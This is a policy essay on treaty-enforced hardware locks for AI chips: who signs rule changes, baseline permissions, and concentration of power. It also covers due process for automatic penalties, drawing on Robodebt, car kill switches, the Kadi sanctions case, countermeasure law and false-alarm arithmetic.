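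Technical measures could also defend against secret extensions. Chips could prove which version of the rules they were running, although a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and then run them at a hidden site. Each approver could instead keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and refused to sign two conflicting versions. Ethereum punishes validators for signing conflicting messages, whereas this processor would prevent an approver from signing them. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

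### Escaping the rules and blocking the repair

The most dangerous case is still a state that frees its own chips from the locks and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. If a change needs every approver's signature, the state's rivals stay under the old limits until the rules expire, and then their chips lock altogether. A majority could extend the rules to keep those chips running, but the limits would remain.

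Requiring four signatures out of five works better here than requiring all five. If North escaped, the other four could sign an update that released their own chips, and North couldn't stop them unless it had an ally. However, the same four could also combine against a state that had done nothing wrong. The approvers could sign an emergency release in advance and leave it with an escrow agent, but then the agent would hold the most important key in the system.

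Another response is to welcome the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, every major power arguably should have to consent to its development. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only the chips used for AI research. A deadlock would then halt the development of new models but leave hospitals and other essential services running.

### Computation that nobody can forbid

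One way to draw that line is a baseline ruleset, a set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its other rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could always allow any work on a small cluster with slow links to the outside world, since criminals could obtain that much computing power anyway. It could also allow jobs that the authorities had permanently signed as safe, such as running an approved chatbot with its safeguards in place.

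A baseline would give a party much less leverage from refusing to sign, because everyday work could continue without its signature. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole would be permanent. The authorities also couldn't withdraw their approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous. And if each state could approve jobs by itself, it could exempt its own projects from the international rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the parties to decide very carefully who may grant these permissions.

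A ratchet would protect owners differently, by letting the rules become looser but never stricter. It would be simple to build. Owners who could decline any update would install only those that gave them more freedom, so no later government could add a new ban or reporting duty. But the first rules would have to be extremely strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious AI accident, governments might forbid all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. Owners could also decline security fixes, and nobody could tighten a limit as training methods improved.

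Two rivals may not need a shared rule-maker. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner places its own chips under rules it can't cancel for a fixed period, and other parties can check that the commitment is in force. North and East could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. They could also take turns committing a few chips at a time, much as Schelling recommended dividing a payment into instalments. A mistake in the rules would last until the commitment expired, but neither state would gain any power over the other's chips. Suspicious governments would probably find this more acceptable than exchanging keys.

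### Dispersing power or concentrating it

A ruleset normally applies to every chip, so the people who write it can't easily single out one owner. But whoever issues licences can shut down a particular company by not renewing its licence. Petrie and colleagues explain that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because an owner could block a signal telling it to stop. The operator of the servers used for location checks could also shut down a company by ignoring messages from its chips.

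Requiring fewer signatures on a licence gives chip owners more protection. A chip that needs a licence from any one of five states stops only if all five refuse, whereas any one state can stop a chip that needs all five signatures. Chips could similarly accept location checks from several countries' servers and hide their identities, so that no server could single out a particular chip. A server might still refuse to answer any chip that stayed anonymous.

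These arrangements protect the states that hold the keys from each other but do much less for everyone else. Five governments acting together could ban a model popular with dissidents, or stop smaller countries from training competitive models. A state with chip factories could gradually leave the system by making chips without locks, but a country that imported all its chips could not. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

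Aarne and Petrie propose that governments limit the system to genuine threats to international security, a limit they could write into their laws or constitutions. Governments would also put the enforcement mechanism only in specialised AI chips, not in personal communication devices. Ideally, the chips would reject any future rule that unfairly targeted one state, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define unfair targeting precisely enough for a machine.

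The legal promises are the weakest of these safeguards because they depend on the governments they are supposed to restrain. Officials could quickly reinterpret "international security". Keeping the locks out of phones and home computers is a stronger protection, since a government that changed its mind would have to replace a great deal of hardware.

The factory also needs supervision, because a manufacturer that secretly added an extra key to each processor could control every chip it sold. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc at the production sites. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, and customers would receive randomly chosen devices so that nobody could direct a compromised batch to a particular buyer.

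Aarne and Petrie argue more broadly that governments will adopt such a system only if they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. In that case they would impose heavy controls anyway, and shared locks could make those controls more open and less intrusive. This is a fair reply to someone who compares shared locks with an unregulated market. It is less convincing in the long term, because the locks would remain even if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, and the governments holding the keys might not want to give them up.

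Requiring several signatures is safer than leaving the key with Nvidia or the US government. But a shared ruleset would give a group of governments the power to decide what all the world's advanced chips may compute, which no group has now. A verification-based agreement would avoid most of this danger, because its devices only prove claims about how their owners use them. An owner could refuse an improper demand for proof and still use its chips, although other states might retaliate.

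## What is owed to a party that is punished automatically?

Suppose a faulty counter locks 10,000 of North's chips, even though North has kept the agreement. Requiring several states to sign the rules would not prevent this mistake. North will want to know why its chips stopped, who will hear its side, and who will pay for the lost work.

Lawyers discuss these questions under the heading of due process, the fair procedure that a government owes people when it takes away their liberty or property. It usually includes:

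1. Notice: the government tells people what it intends to do.
2. Reasons: it explains which rule they broke and what the evidence is.
3. A hearing: they can answer before the decision is final.
4. An impartial judge: somebody with no stake in the result decides.
5. A remedy: if the decision was wrong, somebody reverses it and makes good the loss.

When detection triggers the penalty, the first four can disappear. The penalty may be the only notice, and an error code may be the only reason given. There is no hearing, because nobody makes a decision that an argument could change. Nobody can bribe a program, but it will apply a rule even if its programmers got it wrong. A remedy is still possible, because it comes after the penalty.

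### Arguing with a computer

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) described automated systems in American government that ended people's medical and food benefits, named parents who supposedly owed child support, and kept travellers off aircraft. Some gave no warning, and others produced notices with little explanation, especially if they kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision).

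A later hearing may not help the punished party much. Citron expects hearing officers to show automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Courts disqualify officers who have a personal connection with one side, but not officers who assume the computer is right. Programmers also change rules by accident when translating them into code. Colorado's benefits system made caseworkers say whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy called for the question.

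An expert could examine the code, but American courts would probably refuse to require it. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find an error that wrongly costs 5,000 people $1,000 each. The fee is 200 times what one person has at stake, but correcting the program would save all 5,000 people a total of $5 million. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the benefit to everyone whom the same program will judge. The argument applies equally to AI chips, since investigating one wrongful lock could protect every owner whose chips run the same code.

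She also warns that officials tend to correct only one kind of error. They may study the algorithm if a screening program misses a terrorist, but they probably won't if it flags a four-year-old. Engineers who maintain a treaty's locks would face similar pressure, because a missed violation would cause a scandal while a false alarm would only draw a complaint.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme made people on benefits prove that they had not been overpaid. A computer program compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and raised a debt.

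Averaging a year's income across fortnights gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights without work. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging shows A$1,000 in every fortnight. The student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though they declared everything correctly.

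A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, examined the scheme. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Its own pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Compliance officers had previously examined files and questioned employers, but under Robodebt people had to find records up to five years old or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. If they did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, the department automatically withheld part of their benefits.

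People got notice and a chance to reply, but the program treated a failure to reply as proof against them. A government would be in the same position if it couldn't answer a chip alarm because hackers had disabled its communications.

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the Robodebt scheme attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The Royal Commission found that four oversight bodies had done nothing effective to stop it. A department had concealed critical information from one of them, the Ombudsman. An appeal body for chips would therefore need its own access to the logs and the code.

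The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026. No payment could undo the harm to those accused who had died by suicide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, publication of the algorithms so that independent experts could check them, and a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputed it, unless a law expressly allowed collection. Pausing enforcement during a dispute is sensible for debts, because the government can still collect the money later, but it would be a poor rule for a forbidden training run, which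 could finish during the dispute.

### Cars that will not start

A starter-interrupt device is closer to a hardware lock. Lenders install it in the cars of borrowers with poor credit, and it can beep or stop the car from starting after a missed payment. About 2 million American vehicles had one in 2014, according to CBS News.

USASF Servicing, a loan company in Georgia, sounded warnings in a borrower's car for four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. It wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and gave over 71,000 mistaken warnings, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024). In at least 5,200 cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 more, the company had explicitly promised not to disable the car. USASF did not contest the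 lawsuit, so no trial tested these figures, but it had admitted the errors to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator that sued it.

The devices apparently followed the commands from the company's systems, but those systems were often wrong about who had paid or had made an arrangement. The CFPB stressed in its *Complaint* (2023) that borrowers could not prevent these errors. The court later ordered a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million in relief for this and four other practices, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing LLC*. By then the company was bankrupt. A treaty could guard against this by making the states that operate the locks pay into a compensation fund in advance.

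Some problems would have remained even with better records. PYMNTS repeats a New York Times report about a mother who couldn't drive her very sick child to hospital because her lender had disabled her car over a payment that was three days late. The lender was right about the payment, but the penalty also fell on the child. The California law in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) requires certain dealers to give buyers a way to start a disabled car for at least 24 hours in an emergency. The bill that the California Legislature (2015) considered also required a final warning at least 48 hours before a shutdown.

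In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late payment a kill switch can strand you and your car* (2018), a lawyer who advises companies on consumer law defended kill switches, arguing that borrowers can pay and restart the car, and that some get loans lenders would otherwise refuse. That is a good argument for having the device, but it doesn't justify disabling the wrong car. A similar argument applies to treaties, since East might not sign without a lock.

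### Eleven years on a list

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. Governments had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by copying the UN list into its own law. Kadi, who denied supporting terrorism, had no hearing and did not see the evidence.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's asset freeze as it applied to Kadi. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision. The judges accepted that Kadi could not be warned in advance, because he might have moved the money, but they held that the authorities should have given him reasons afterwards and a real chance to challenge them. The court kept the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent him a short summary of the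 accusations and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour a second time, because the EU had not produced evidence for any of the accusations.

The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012. He had applied to the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer whose office the Security Council created in 2009 after years of criticism. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. Like snapback, this rule reverses which outcome needs the votes, but it does so in favour of the accused. The office still depends on governments to share their evidence, and it covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

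The Kadi judgments support locking AI chips first and explaining afterwards if a warning would let a violator finish or hide the work. They also suggest that the explanation and the hearing need deadlines. A bank can still return frozen money after eleven years, but a chip locked for that long would be obsolete.

### The law of countermeasures

International law has its own rules for punishment between states. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press another state to stop a breach or repair its effects. For example, the injured state might suspend its own duties under a trade treaty. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in a set of articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. The table applies the main conditions to an automatic chip shutdown.

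| Condition | Would an automatic shutdown meet it? |
|---|---|
| The other state has actually committed a breach | Not after a false alarm |
| The injured state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to protect its rights | A brief pause might qualify as urgent; a permanent shutdown without warning would not |
| The response is proportionate to the injury | Stopping the forbidden run probably is; stopping every chip in the country is not |
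| As far as possible, the injured state can later resume its duties | Yes for a pause; no if the lock destroys the chips |
| The response ends when the other state complies | Only if the chips unlock without a rival's consent |
| It respects fundamental human rights | Not if it shuts down systems that hospitals need |

Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was a disproportionate response because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

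If North accepted the lock in a treaty, a shutdown under the treaty's terms would not strictly be a countermeasure, because North had consented to it. States may also agree on special rules between themselves. But North did not agree to have its chips shut down because of a faulty counter, and it can't sign away the basic rights of its hospital patients. The conditions on countermeasures are therefore a good guide to what the treaty should contain.

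### Two wrong locks a day

Suppose the guarantee processors check 20 million chips once a day, roughly the number of frontier AI chips in the world, and give one false alarm in 10 million checks. They would lock two chips wrongly each day, or 730 a year. If real violations are ten times rarer than false alarms, they cause 0.2 alarms a day. Even if the processors catch every violation, the share of alarms that are true is only

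**0.2/(0.2 + 2) = 1/11**

The next table keeps real violations at 0.2 a day and changes the accuracy of the check.

| False alarms | Wrong locks a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million checks | 20 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 | 10 in 11 |

Even if a check wrongly accuses an owner only once in 10 million times, ten out of eleven accused owners can be innocent if real violations are rare enough. In that case, locking a chip on an alarm alone makes sense only if ignoring a real violation would do more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful lock. A one-hour pause could easily pass that test, but blowing the chip's fuses might not.

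A large training run needs many chips, so the treaty could greatly improve these odds by having the system ignore isolated alarms. If the system acted only when at least two chips in the same group of 1,000 raised an alarm on the same day, and errors were independent, false alarms would trigger it about once in 27 years worldwide.

However, errors are often not independent. One mistake at Ankr led to penalties for 39 validators. Similarly, a faulty software update could set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, and the two-chip rule would not catch the mistake. The treaty should therefore require that simultaneous alarms in many unrelated data centres be treated as a probable fault, and that engineers check them before anything permanent happens.

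### What each protection costs in time

The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, or 3.5% of a limit of 10²⁵. We can use this rate to compare what different protections would give a violator.

| Protection | Cost in speed | How a violator could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay before the lock | 7% of the limit with 10,000 chips; 69% with 100,000 | Finish the last part of a forbidden run during the delay |
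| Graduated penalties | However long the milder steps last | Accept the mild steps as a cost and stop before the severe one |
| Suspension pending appeal | The whole appeal; 29 days is enough for a full run on 10,000 chips | Appeal against every lock |
| Compensation after a mistake | None | Provoke false alarms to collect the money |
| Exemption for hospitals and other essential services | None elsewhere; no lock at all on exempt machines | Hide forbidden work on exempt machines |

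A fixed delay helps the owner of the largest cluster most. The treaty could instead allow a fixed number of further operations, such as 1% of the limit. That would give the 10,000-chip cluster just under seven hours to report a fault, and a 100,000-chip cluster about 42 minutes. Because 42 minutes might be too short for a human review, very large clusters would need staff on call.

An immediate pause is still better than a delay, provided it stops only the suspicious training run and the owner gets the evidence at once. A panel could then rule within 72 hours. If a chip earns $3 an hour, pausing 10,000 chips for that long costs about $2.2 million, which a fund could easily repay. Destroying them by mistake would cost roughly $310 million at the 2025 price of an H100. Payments should fall slightly short of the full loss, so nobody profits from a false alarm. Having to pay would also give the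 states that finance the fund a reason to correct the errors that Citron expects officials to neglect.

The treaty must also specify what happens to the lock if the panel can't agree. If the lock ends by default, a violator needs only one ally on the panel to escape it, but if it stays, a hostile member can keep an innocent state's run paused. The default could depend on the evidence, so that a lock based on a weak signal lapses after 72 hours, while one based on matching signals from hundreds of chips stays until the panel lifts it.

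North might have to reveal secret work to prove its innocence, and a rival could cause false alarms to force it to do so. Panel members could inspect the logs on North's premises without taking copies, but a government that distrusted them might prefer to lose the run.

### Is a signature enough?

If North signed the treaty, it agreed to some risk of mistakes. USASF's borrowers had also signed contracts, but people who need a car and can't get credit elsewhere have little choice. California protects such borrowers whatever they have signed. A country that could buy advanced chips only with the lock installed would have similarly little choice. Consent means more if a state could have refused, knew the error rate and can still leave.

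Other people and states never consented. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. But if every major manufacturer builds in the lock, a country outside the treaty that imports its chips will be subject to the rules anyway. At a minimum, it should have the same access to reasons, appeals and compensation as the members, especially since it has no vote on the rules. Companies and patients should be able to appeal directly, because their own government may not want to take up their case. Kadi spent years fighting a decision that governments had made about him.

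Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies should adopt automated tools only where the tools strengthen the foundations of an agency's legitimacy. A lock could pass that test in one respect, because it can treat powerful and weak states alike, while vetoes prevent the Security Council from doing so. The lock would fail the test if only the states that designed it could understand or contest its decisions.

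### Room to disobey

The legal philosopher Roger Brownsword objects to technology that makes wrongdoing impossible, because it also takes away the chance to choose to do right. A more practical objection is that disobedience can expose a bad rule. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf beyond America's territorial waters, without clear support in existing law. Other governments made similar claims, and a 1958 convention recognised such rights. If a machine had blocked the first claim, the law might have changed much more slowly.

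The reply is that some breaches can't be undone. Australia could repay the money it had wrongly collected, but no court could recall a pathogen designed with a forbidden model. A state that disobeyed would also impose the risk on everyone else. This reply is convincing for computations that could plausibly lead to such a disaster. It is much weaker for a reporting rule, or for a limit that better training methods have made obsolete, because a penalty after the breach would be enough.

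The parties could allow open disobedience while still blocking secret cheating. For example, North could override the lock by announcing that it was doing so, which would forfeit its bond and release East's chips from the same limit at the same moment, so East would lose little time. North could then train its vaccine model without East's signature and defend the decision afterwards. But the override would be dangerous if a single run could cause a catastrophe or give North a decisive advantage before East caught up. So the parties would need a second, higher limit that no party could override alone, and they would have to set it without knowing exactly where the danger begins.
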